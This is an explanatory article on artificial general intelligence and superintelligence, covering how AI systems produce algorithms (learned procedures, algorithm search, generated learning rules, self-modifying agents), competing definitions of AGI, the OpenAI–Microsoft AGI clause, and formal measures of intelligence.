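# Artificial general intelligence, superintelligence, and AI that generates its own algorithms

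## What an algorithm is, and four ways an AI can produce one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though researchers disagree about which people, which tasks and how well. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in virtually all cognitive domains, though its definitions also vary. Both terms describe how much a system can do. People who discuss them often also claim that AI can generate its own algorithms, whereas older software only carried out instructions that people wrote. This claim is about where a system's methods come from. It has at least four meanings, and evidence for one is usually not evidence for the others.

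### One small task, done twice

An algorithm is a finite, exact procedure that turns an input into an output. A program is an algorithm written in a language that a computer can execute. Suppose the task is to put three numbers, say 8, 3 and 5, in ascending order. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, gives a short hand-written program for this. It compares the third number with the second and swaps them if the third is smaller. It then does the same with the third and the first, and finally with the second and the first. On 8, 3, 5 the first comparison changes nothing, the second gives 5, 3, 8, and the last gives 3, 5, 8. A reader can check that this works for any three numbers: two comparisons are enough to bring the largest to the end, and the remaining one settles the other two. (Neri claims no originality for it and thinks somebody very likely wrote it before.)

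A neural network can do the same task without containing any such lines. It is a long chain of arithmetic controlled by numbers called weights. People choose the network's layout, and the weights are set by training. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Each training example was a jumbled list, then a separator, then the same list in order. Their illustration of the format is 8, 3, 5, separator, 3, 5, 8, although their standard lists held ten different numbers between 0 and 50.

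Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights. They start as random numbers, so the first outputs are guesses. At each position after the separator, the network gives a probability to every number that might come next. A formula called the loss function scores how far those probabilities are from the right answer, and a training algorithm moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers this error score. Urdshals and Urdshals trained their network on 150,000 lists, 512 at a time, and it learned most of the task in about the first hundred steps.

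They could also describe the procedure that training had produced, building on an earlier analysis of the same model. One group of weights makes the network draw mainly on the smallest number in the list that is larger than the number it has just written. Another group copies that number to the output. So 3 follows the separator, 5 follows 3, and 8 follows 5. This description is idealized, because in the actual network two parallel units, called attention heads, later divided the range of numbers between them, each copying its own stretches. Finding the next larger number and copying it is a different method from Neri's swaps. It is a learned procedure, meaning one that training has formed in a network's weights and that nobody wrote down.

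A language model is a much larger network that gets its weights in the same way as the sorting network, but by predicting the next fragment of text in a document instead of the next number.

In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained slightly larger transformers to sort 16 numbers. They gave every network the same data in the same order and varied only the random starting weights. The networks learned two different procedures. Both were perfect on random lists of the training length, but one failed on longer lists and could not sort a shuffled run of consecutive numbers, such as 41 to 56. Random training lists almost never contain only consecutive numbers, so this fault did not show up in the error score. The faulty network follows an exact procedure, but strictly speaking it is not a sorting algorithm,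 because it gives the sorted list nearly all the time rather than always. A few lines of reasoning can rule out such exceptions in Neri's program, whereas in a network someone has to search for them.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The dispute over whether a machine can devise its own method is older than electronic computers. In the 1830s Charles Babbage began designing the Analytical Engine, a mechanical calculator that would take its instructions from punched cards, but he never completed it. Ada Lovelace translated an article about the machine, and in *Notes by the Translator*, which she added in 1843, she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of its powers. The engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", she wrote, and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Later versions of the remark usually add the word "only", which is not in her sentence,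 but she goes on to say that the engine has no power of anticipating mathematical truths, which implies much the same limit.

She wrote in her notes that the engine could work out results no person had ever calculated, and that it might even compose music if someone could express the rules of harmony in a suitable form. But people must first know the series of operations to go through. The cards specify those operations, and the mechanism keeps them separate from the numbers it works on. Her objection is therefore specifically about algorithms, since people have to supply the procedure that the machine follows to produce a result.

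The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) gave her several answers, some stronger than others. He granted that the evidence available to her gave no reason to credit machines with originality. But he pointed out that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer. With enough storage and speed, it could imitate any other machine that works in discrete steps, so if any such machine can originate something, the Engine could too. To critics who held that a machine can never surprise us, he replied that machines surprised him all the time, because a person can know the rules without seeing all their consequences. That is true but barely answers Lovelace, who had not denied it.

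Turing's better answer is the learning machine. He estimated that about sixty programmers, working steadily for fifty years, might write a program that imitates an adult mind. He proposed instead to write a much simpler "child" program and educate it, partly through reward and punishment signals that make the preceding behaviour more or less likely to recur. The experimenter would test how well one child machine learned, then try another, in a process like evolution but faster. The teacher of such a machine, he wrote, will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". If so, a person can get a machine to learn a task without knowing how to order it to perform that task.

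Turing asked how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules are supposed to describe completely how it will react. He answered that learning changes lesser rules, which are valid only temporarily, and he compared the arrangement to the Constitution of the United States. The sorting network fits this comparison well because its layout and training algorithm stay fixed while only its weights change.

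Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and in his own experiments he had taught a child machine only "a few things". Trained networks now provide the evidence he lacked. Urdshals and Urdshals did not need to know the next-larger-number method to get a network that uses it, which defeats the objection that people must know the procedure first. A weaker objection remains, which is that people chose the task, wrote the examples and built the thing that learned. Turing replied that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching. That may be right, but it makes originality a matter of degree, and the useful question about any particular system is which parts people supplied.

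### Four meanings of "AI generates its own algorithms"

The learned procedure is the most common meaning, since every trained network contains something like one. The people who train a network don't write this procedure, but their choices, even ones that look trivial, can determine which one it learns. In one experiment by Gatmiry and colleagues, 26% of the networks learned the sorting method that works on longer lists. Making the second layer's random starting weights slightly larger raised that to 100%, and enlarging the first layer's instead lowered it to zero.

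Algorithm search produces what looks like ordinary software. A system generates many candidate programs, and an evaluator, usually another program, scores them so that the search can build on the best. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, treated writing a sorting program as a single-player game in which each move adds one processor instruction. Their system, DeepMind's AlphaDev, played the game using a neural network to guide its search. The evaluator ran each candidate on test lists and rewarded it for correct output and for being short or fast. For sorting three numbers, AlphaDev found a program of 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human benchmark. It saved the instruction at a point where the human version takes the smallest of three values, A, B and C. An earlier comparison has already ensured that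 B is no larger than C, so taking the smaller of A and B is enough.

Mankowitz and colleagues also stated that an exhaustive search had shown that no program shorter than 17 instructions exists. Neri answered with one of 14 instructions, which contains a loop, and one of 15, which does not. The straightforward program described earlier compiles to 18 instructions, but in Neri's timings AlphaDev's program took between 6% and 29% longer to run than that one. The instruction counts may not be comparable, because AlphaDev worked with a subset of the processor's instructions and Neri's 15-instruction program relies on a table of values prepared in advance. People chose the permitted moves and scoring of the game AlphaDev played, and its program is "best" only at that game. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve, a later system of the same kind,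 as a combination of model-written code, automated evaluation and evolutionary search.

An AI can also generate a learning rule, which is an algorithm for training other networks, so a good rule could affect everything trained with it. For the sorting network, people wrote the rule that turns an error score into a change of weights. Researchers also worked out the rules for reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, by hand over many years. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) makes this point and describes an attempt to have a machine discover a whole rule from data. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach with a system called DiscoRL. Its rule has the learner make predictions of a kind that nobody specified, and some of them detected large rewards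 shortly before they arrived.

Self-modification means that a system changes its own code, or the code or training of its successor. Turing also thought that machines that modify their own programs were a possibility of the near future. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) presents a coding agent, a program that calls a language model to write software, that edits its own source code. Tests score each new version, and an archive keeps versions for further editing. The agent cannot edit the process that runs the archive. In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues made the part that proposes changes editable too. In both projects, the language model's weights stayed frozen and only the software around the model changed.

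The table sets out what people contributed to one example of each. In all four they also provided the computing power.

| Meaning and example | What the machine produced | Goal and evaluator from people | Data or tests from people | Starting material from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned procedure: sorting network of Urdshals and Urdshals | Weights that sort | Predict the next number; loss function | 150,000 lists with their sorted versions | Network layout, random weights, training algorithm |
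| Algorithm search: AlphaDev, by Mankowitz and colleagues | A 17-instruction program | Correct and short; automatic scoring | Test lists with the right answers | Permitted instructions, rules of the game, an untrained network |
| Generated learning rule: DiscoRL | A rule for updating weights | Agents that earn more reward | Environments for the agents to learn in | The outer procedure that adjusts the rule |
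| Self-modification: agents of Zhang and colleagues | Rewritten agent code | Higher scores on set tasks; fixed evaluation | Tasks in coding, paper review, robotics and the grading of mathematics | A frozen language model, a simple first agent and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing which version to modify next |

The human contribution does not shrink steadily down the table. The self-modifying agents rewrite the most sophisticated material, but they start from a finished language model, which gives them far more to begin with than the sorting network's random weights. The goal and evaluator column changes least, since in every row people decided what would count as better and the machine worked towards that.

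### Generality is a separate property

None of this requires a general system. AlphaDev is narrow AI, meaning it performs well at one task or a few related ones. It writes very short low-level programs and cannot hold a conversation, yet its sorting routines went into a standard C++ library with several million users. The sorting network is even narrower, and it also contains a method that nobody gave it.

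Generality does not require self-modification either. A language model can answer questions about law, chemistry and cooking with the same fixed weights. A future system could match people across most cognitive tasks and still not modify its own code, because its developers gave it no access or because it was bad at that task.

The two properties do come together in the idea of an intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. A machine able enough to redesign itself would produce a better redesigner, and so on, very fast. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* says that whether a system can reliably redesign and upgrade itself matters more here than whether it counts as AGI. It adds that current systems still depend on people to set goals, design experiments and decide which changes are progress. Whether ability at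 other tasks carries over to self-redesign depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues observe that it plausibly does for a coding agent, since editing its own source code is a coding task. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at modifying its own code.

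## Definitions of artificial general intelligence

Researchers and companies define AGI so differently that a system can qualify under one definition and fall well short under another.

### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could replace people in nearly any industrial or military operation. Hardly anyone adopted the term. A few years later, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel needed a title for a collection of essays, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, independently suggested the same phrase. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published the book in 2007, and The Motley Fool's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman Says He Thinks Astra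 Might Be AGI* (2026) credits it with bringing the phrase into the mainstream. The two editors described systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that could also learn to solve problems new to them.

In the late 1990s, many AI researchers worked on single tasks such as chess, where IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that researchers used the term "AGI" to call for a return to the original goal of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI then, considered the term pejorative. She thought it arbitrarily divided the field into people doing meaningful work and people wasting their time on games, although some of the work on games later helped advance machine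 intelligence.

The goal has also narrowed. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, play office politics and grease a car. Computers turned out to be good at many things people find hard, such as long calculations, but bad at things people find easy, such as folding laundry. Mitchell says that once this was obvious, the common definitions lost their connection with the physical world. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Physical tasks were left out because machines were bad at them, which is a poor reason to exclude them from a definition of general ability.

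### What the definitions measure

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* separates two conditions: the system has to be capable across many kinds of work, and it has to do the work without a person directing every step. The definition is attractive because anyone can compare it with what happens in workplaces. But OpenAI does not say which humans the system must outperform, or whether to count work by tasks, jobs or wages. Unpaid work, such as raising one's own children, presumably doesn't count at all. It is also unclear whether the system must be doing the work or only be able to do it. Employers may be slow to adopt a capable system because of regulation, cost or customers' preference for people.

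Small changes in wording can change whether a system counts as AGI. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI once defined AGI as a system that can do "all economically valuable work" at least as well as people. Under that definition, a system doesn't qualify if people remain better at even one trade, but it could if "all" were replaced with "most". *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (The Next Web, 2026) gives the company's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans, with no mention of work.

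In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. They rate systems on performance and breadth. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles, respectively, of adults with the relevant skill. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. To qualify for a level, a general system must reach it on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of 2023 at Emerging. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) notes that they reserved the description closest to what most people had meant by AGI for the Competent level, which no public system had reached.

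Morris and colleagues give precise percentiles, but as Scientific American points out, they did not specify which tasks to use, how many of them make a system general, or how to establish the human benchmarks. These choices can change a system's rating considerably. If "most" means more than half, a system at the 95th percentile on 60 of 100 tasks and below the median on the other 40 is an Expert AGI. If 25 of its strong tasks are then removed, perhaps because they are near-duplicates, the same system is strong on 35 of 75 tasks, which is less than half, and falls two levels to Emerging.

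A third approach borrows from psychology. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists developed over many decades of testing people. The ten abilities on the list, which have equal weight, are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Hendrycks and colleagues test each ability separately and add up the scores, with a total of 100% corresponding to the well-educated adult.

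This fills the biggest gap in the DeepMind scale because it comes with a list of what to test. However, the equal weights are a choice, and someone who gave reasoning more weight than hearing would get a different total. A more basic problem is that the list describes human abilities. People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, so a fairly short test can indicate a lot about what a person can do. Nobody knows whether the same correlations hold in machines. Mitchell similarly objects to giving AI systems the SAT or the bar exam, because a machine may be unable to do what a human with the same score could. Scoring the ten abilities separately reduces this problem, but each score still comes from a sample of questions.

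The engineer François Chollet rejects skill as the thing to measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of prior knowledge, experience and how hard it is to generalize. His reason is that a developer can buy skill at almost any fixed task with enough data or enough built-in knowledge, and the result then says little about the system's intelligence. Much simplified, his measure is the average, over many tasks, of

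D / (P + E)

where D is how far a task goes beyond what the training examples already show, P is the relevant knowledge the system started with, and E is its experience. Suppose two systems play a card game equally well, but one learned it from ten hands and the other from ten million. With the same starting knowledge, the system that needed ten hands is far more intelligent by this measure.

Chollet's formula sets no threshold for AGI and does not include the value of what a system can already do. Its quantities cannot be calculated exactly, because he defines them through the length of the shortest program that solves a task, and no general procedure can find that length. In practice, researchers use Chollet's ARC-AGI tests, which are sets of unfamiliar puzzles, as a substitute. Aguilera Briones concludes that DeepMind's levels, the psychological profile and Chollet's efficiency are three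 different quantities, not rival estimates of one. That seems right, so better measurement alone will not bring them into agreement.

### One system under four definitions

Suppose a system writes code as well as the top 1% of programmers and does most other computer work at about the 60th percentile of professionals. Its weights do not change while it is in use, and it starts each day with no record of the day before. If someone explains a company's filing rules to it on Monday, it will need the explanation again on Tuesday.

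| Definition | Is it AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Depends on what "work" means | It may pass if work is a list of separate tasks. It probably fails if work means holding a job, since most employees build on what they learned earlier. |
| DeepMind's levels | Competent, or only Emerging | It beats the median at most tasks, but learning new skills is one of the required abilities, and Morris and colleagues give no weight for it. Its coding alone is at Virtuoso level. |
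| Psychological profile | No | It scores zero for storing long-term memories, so its total cannot exceed 90% even if everything else is perfect. |
| Chollet's efficiency | Impossible to tell | Its coding skill is irrelevant. Someone would have to measure how quickly it learns an unfamiliar task within one day. |

The verdicts change again if the developers use the software around the model, called a harness, to have the system write notes every evening and read them every morning. Morris and colleagues judge only what a system can do, so by their definition good notes are as useful as a memory, and an employer applying the charter would probably agree. Hendrycks and colleagues would disagree. They use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a strength in one ability hides a weakness in another, such as a system that holds masses of text in working memory because it cannot store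 anything for longer. Their view has practical support, since a person who relied on a notebook instead of memory would struggle once it reached a thousand pages.

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes a test in which this weakness would soon show. A judge designs several days of work that a person can do through a computer, such as training as a call centre operator and then taking calls and receiving feedback. The AI passes if it does the job as well as a skilled human. The judge doesn't reveal the job in advance, so developers cannot tune their system to it, as they can with a published set of questions. The forgetful system would probably fail on the second day unless its notes were good. Ng's test is closer to what most people expect of AGI than a list of exam questions is, but a pass in one job is weak evidence about the others,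 so many judges would have to try many jobs.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a large commercial agreement depended on the definition of AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the phrase reflected a condition under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The definition in OpenAI's charter was too loose to determine whether that condition had been met.

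The two companies reportedly replaced it with a profit threshold in an undisclosed 2023 agreement. OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total, according to documents that The Information described in December 2024 and that Willison cites through a TechCrunch summary. The threshold can be checked against financial accounts, but it measures profit rather than generality. A narrow system that designed very profitable drugs might meet it, while a system that matched people at everything might not if competitors sold equally good systems cheaply.

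In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI that it made. Until the panel verified AGI, Microsoft would keep its share of OpenAI's revenue and its exclusive rights to sell access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end on verification or after 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 and cover models made after AGI. These terms gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft one to dispute it, so an outside panel is sensible. But the announcement did not name the panel's members or give the definition they would apply.

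The arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies jointly stated that the contractual definition and the process were still unchanged. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but lost exclusivity. The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison infers from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applies. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that the clause was removed, and Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the panel and any formal duty to announce AGI were removed too. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in September that the term no longer had any contractual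 effect.

### The claim that AGI has already arrived

Brockman closed the briefing on GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. He told reporters that he had once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment, but that it had come in bits and pieces. Fortune reports that he sees a model's ability to operate a computer as a possible starting point. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). The launch materials contain no formal claim that OpenAI has reached AGI. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia,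 said without qualification that AGI had arrived.

The charter would have been the obvious standard for OpenAI to use. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* notes that OpenAI published no Astra result at launch for GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks across 44 occupations. The newsletter acknowledges that a high score would not have proved AGI, because GDPval tests single tasks rather than jobs that last for months, and that the missing score does not disprove it. Still, OpenAI did not show that Astra meets the charter's definition.

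A better argument for "yes" starts from what we expect of people. No human is good at most occupations, and we still call human intelligence general, so gaps in a machine's abilities should not disqualify it either. On that view it is enough that current systems match or beat educated adults over a wide range of cognitive tasks. Mondaq's *The Hornet Guide To AGI And AI Risk* reaches this verdict for one of four meanings of AGI that it distinguishes. The ability to reason and synthesize knowledge has reached the human level, it concludes from benchmarks, although unevenly. The ability to act in the world and produce results still has a long way to go, especially in complex and unfamiliar settings. (The remaining two meanings are inner experience and moral and social behaviour, which the definitions above leave aside.)

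Critics doubt that benchmarks can support even this much. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers and benchmark creators warned that Astra's record scores relied on heavily optimized prompts. The organization behind the ARC-AGI puzzles said that a near-perfect score on them did not prove AGI, because the puzzles are closed worlds with fixed rules, while the real world is open-ended. Comparing the system with people can also weaken the case for AGI as well as support it. A person who knows nothing about accountancy can usually learn it over some months at work, and the forgetful system lacked this kind of learning.

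Aguilera Briones used several families of definitions to test the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions that count performance on tasks supported the claim. Scales such as DeepMind's, the psychological profile and Chollet's definition based on efficiency did not. The claim could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that the systems were replacing labour, and people who think the term is empty refused to give a verdict. The evidence came from 2024 and 2025 sources, so the test did not assess Astra. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, and says that other people need to repeat the exercise.

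Aguilera Briones proposes fixing a definition before judging any claim that AGI has arrived. "Better than the average human at cognitive tasks", for example, is too incomplete to serve as a definition because it doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort each side is allowed. Aguilera Briones also wants an audit of who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check it and who may revise it. A company that profits from a finding that AGI has arrived may still have written a good definition, but outsiders have reason to check it. An audit of the Microsoft agreement would have shown two interested parties using a definition they had not published, with no outside certification until October 2025.

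This discipline is useful mainly because it stops people from choosing a definition after seeing the scores, but it doesn't tell them which definition to choose. Aguilera Briones accepts that and suspects no evidence could settle the choice, because calling something intelligent is partly praise, and people disagree about what deserves it. When Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 in 2023, their critics largely agreed with them about what the model could do and disputed only whether it amounted to general intelligence.

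### Whether to keep the term

Some researchers would rather not use the term AGI. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural", and called AGI "a very good marketing slogan". In her view, different problems need different abilities, and these can work against each other. For example, young children learn fast and flexibly but, for related reasons, are poor long-term planners. OpenAI's charter names building AGI as the company's purpose, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has also criticized the term. He called it "not a super useful term" in August 2025. A few days before the Astra launch, he said it was at best very poorly defined and that he had been about to call it "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra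 model release*.

Gopnik's argument is weaker than her slogan suggests. If abilities conflict, no system can be best at everything, but most definitions of AGI require only human-level ability across most tasks, which trade-offs do not rule out.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the goal of AGI creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things, and that the vague word "general" lets researchers put off deciding what a system is for and whom it should serve. They recommend setting more goals and making them more specific. Bryson's memory of the early 2000s supports this, since work on narrow goals then produced methods that proved useful well beyond them.

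Ng agrees that AGI has become "a term of hype" and thinks the hype does damage. He has met high-school students who avoid certain fields because they expect AI to make those fields pointless, and chief executives who plan investments around abilities that he thinks will not arrive in time. He blames companies that promise AGI within a few quarters but privately use a much easier definition than the public does. He wants to repair the term rather than abandon it, and argues that a demanding public test would deflate exaggerated claims and give developers a clear target.

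An aim can also be useful before anyone has defined it precisely. Goertzel and Legg could not have said exactly what would count as AGI, but the term gave people who wanted to build broadly capable machines a common name for their aim when chess programs were getting the attention. Doctors try to improve health without an agreed definition of it. Researchers can tell that one system is more general than another while disagreeing about where the line for AGI should go. Chollet's dissatisfaction with the existing measures led him to develop a new kind of test. These examples answer the complaint that AGI is too vague an aim to direct any work, but not the complaint that a single grand aim crowds out others.

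The reply does not work for contracts and laws, because someone has to decide on a particular day whether a condition is met. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that writing a regulation to fit every definition of AGI is "simply impossible". OpenAI and Microsoft could not make the term work between themselves and eventually used dates and a cap on payments instead. For safety decisions, companies can name the ability that worries them without deciding whether a model is AGI. OpenAI restricts some of Astra's functions because the model crossed the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Business Standard describes that threshold as the ability to find unknown vulnerabilities and build working exploits against well-defended systems largely on its own.

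## Definitions of superintelligence

Researchers agree more on what superintelligence means than on what AGI means. They differ mainly on whether a superintelligence has to outperform one person or a large organization. Since 2025, companies and politicians have also used the word for other things, including ordinary software.

### Good's machine and Bostrom's three forms

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The machine has to far surpass the best person at each activity, so one that outclassed every physicist but wrote worse novels than a good novelist would not qualify. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion relies on this standard, because designing machines is one of those activities. But he compared the machine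 only with individuals, and people design complicated machines in teams. A machine could be better than each engineer at a chip company and still design worse chips than the company does.

The most quoted definition of superintelligence is from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program does not qualify because it outperforms humans in only one domain. Bostrom distinguishes three forms such an intellect could take.

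A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a mind running ten thousand times as fast as a brain, which could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon and do fifty years of human thinking in less than two days. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, organized so well that together they vastly outperform anything that exists now, including companies and scientific communities. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, and Bostrom illustrates it with the gap between people and other animals. A chimpanzee would not prove Pythagoras' theorem even with ten thousand times as long to think or ten thousand colleagues.

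Bostrom argued that each form of superintelligence (speed, collective or quality) could eventually build the other two, so all three have the same reach in the long run. This is plausible if the first form to arrive is good at AI research. Speed and collective superintelligence would be easier to recognize than quality superintelligence, because observers can measure how long a system takes and count its copies, but they have no unit for quality.

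Two of the forms follow fairly directly from running a mind as software. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists advantages of being digital that grow with computing power. Developers can speed a system up with better hardware. They can also copy it together with everything it has learned, whereas every human expert needs years of training. The copies can then share what they learn. An AI no smarter than a person might therefore become superintelligent through speed or numbers alone, although the report describes organizing millions of copies into an effective group as an unsolved problem.

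Some definitions also include self-improvement. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes a scale on which superintelligence means being better than humans at any task, and offers a proof that an agent two levels lower will reach superintelligence if it improves itself fast enough. The proof assumes this rate of improvement, and whether any real agent improves that fast is the difficult question. It seems better to keep self-improvement out of the definition, as with AGI.

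### Google DeepMind's standard

Genewein and colleagues, who include Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, use AGI to mean the Competent level on the DeepMind scale, which is set at the median person. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are. They define superintelligence, or ASI, as superhuman across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. This excludes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

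One definition of ASI requires a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Such a group is roughly equivalent to a whole specialized research field or a large corporation. The system should also be faster, by a factor of perhaps ten or more. If the group has 20,000 members, they put in 200,000 person-years of work, and the system has about one year to do better. The system may consist of millions of copies, so the comparison is between two organizations.

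The definition limits the experts to 2010 technology because human ability depends on tools such as textbooks and computers. If the experts were allowed to use anything they invented, they could first build a superintelligence and then have it solve the problem, so no machine would ever count as better than people. Genewein and colleagues judge that a group with 2010 technology could not build a superintelligence in ten years. Bostrom dealt with a similar problem by tying collective superintelligence to the performance levels of the early twenty-first century. A drawback of the fixed date is that a system could qualify as superintelligent and still lose to a group of experts using the tools of its own time.

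Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition they call "human obsolescence", under which a system would be superintelligent if it did just as well alone as with a large group of people helping. This may be a much higher bar. In chess, for example, a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone for some years after Deep Blue's victory. If people can use AI to amplify their abilities, they might keep contributing long after AI has overtaken them. Genewein and colleagues also reject the definition because it invites the mistaken conclusion that people would be obsolete. Even if people could add nothing to the thinking, somebody would still have to use the system to produce things that people want.

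Nobody could run the main comparison either. A huge team of experts would have to work for ten years without anything invented since 2010, on one problem after another. In practice, people would have to judge from individual cases, such as a system solving in months a problem that had stalled a whole field for decades. One such success would be little evidence of ability on "virtually all" tasks. Genewein and colleagues call their descriptions informal, and the descriptions leave a wide gap between AGI and ASI. A system at expert level in every field but above it in none would fall into that gap, although they say it would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, since no person is an expert in everything.

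### A formal measure and its upper limit

They are content with loose descriptions partly because they have a formal measure in the background. Legg and Hutter published it in 2007. It gives an agent, meaning anything that acts and receives rewards, a score for how well it does on average across every task that a computer could set:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

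- π is the agent, described as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward is at most 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces μ.
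- Υ(π) is the agent's score.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight, since every extra bit of program halves the weight.

Suppose only two environments exist. Each is a game of ten button presses in which every correct press earns a reward of 0.1. The correct button is always the left one in the first game and always the right one in the second. The agent cannot tell which game it is in until it sees whether its first press is rewarded. Let the shortest programs be 3 bits long for the left game and 5 bits for the right game (real ones would be much longer), so the weights are 1/8 and 1/32.

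| Agent | Reward in left game | Reward in right game | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 1.0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Starts left, switches if unpaid | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.125 + 0.028 = 0.153 |
| Starts right, switches if unpaid | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1125 + 0.031 = 0.144 |

Learning and starting with the simpler hypothesis both raise the score. Getting everything right in both games would score 0.156, but no agent can do this because the first press is a guess.

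When the sum includes all computable environments, the agent with the highest possible score is Hutter's AIXI. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and starts by giving simpler hypotheses higher probability. After each observation, it updates the probabilities and chooses the action with the highest expected reward over the whole future it is planning for. In the two-game world, AIXI would be the agent that starts left and switches. The agent that starts right beats it in the right game, but no agent has a higher weighted average, so this scale of intelligence has a maximum.

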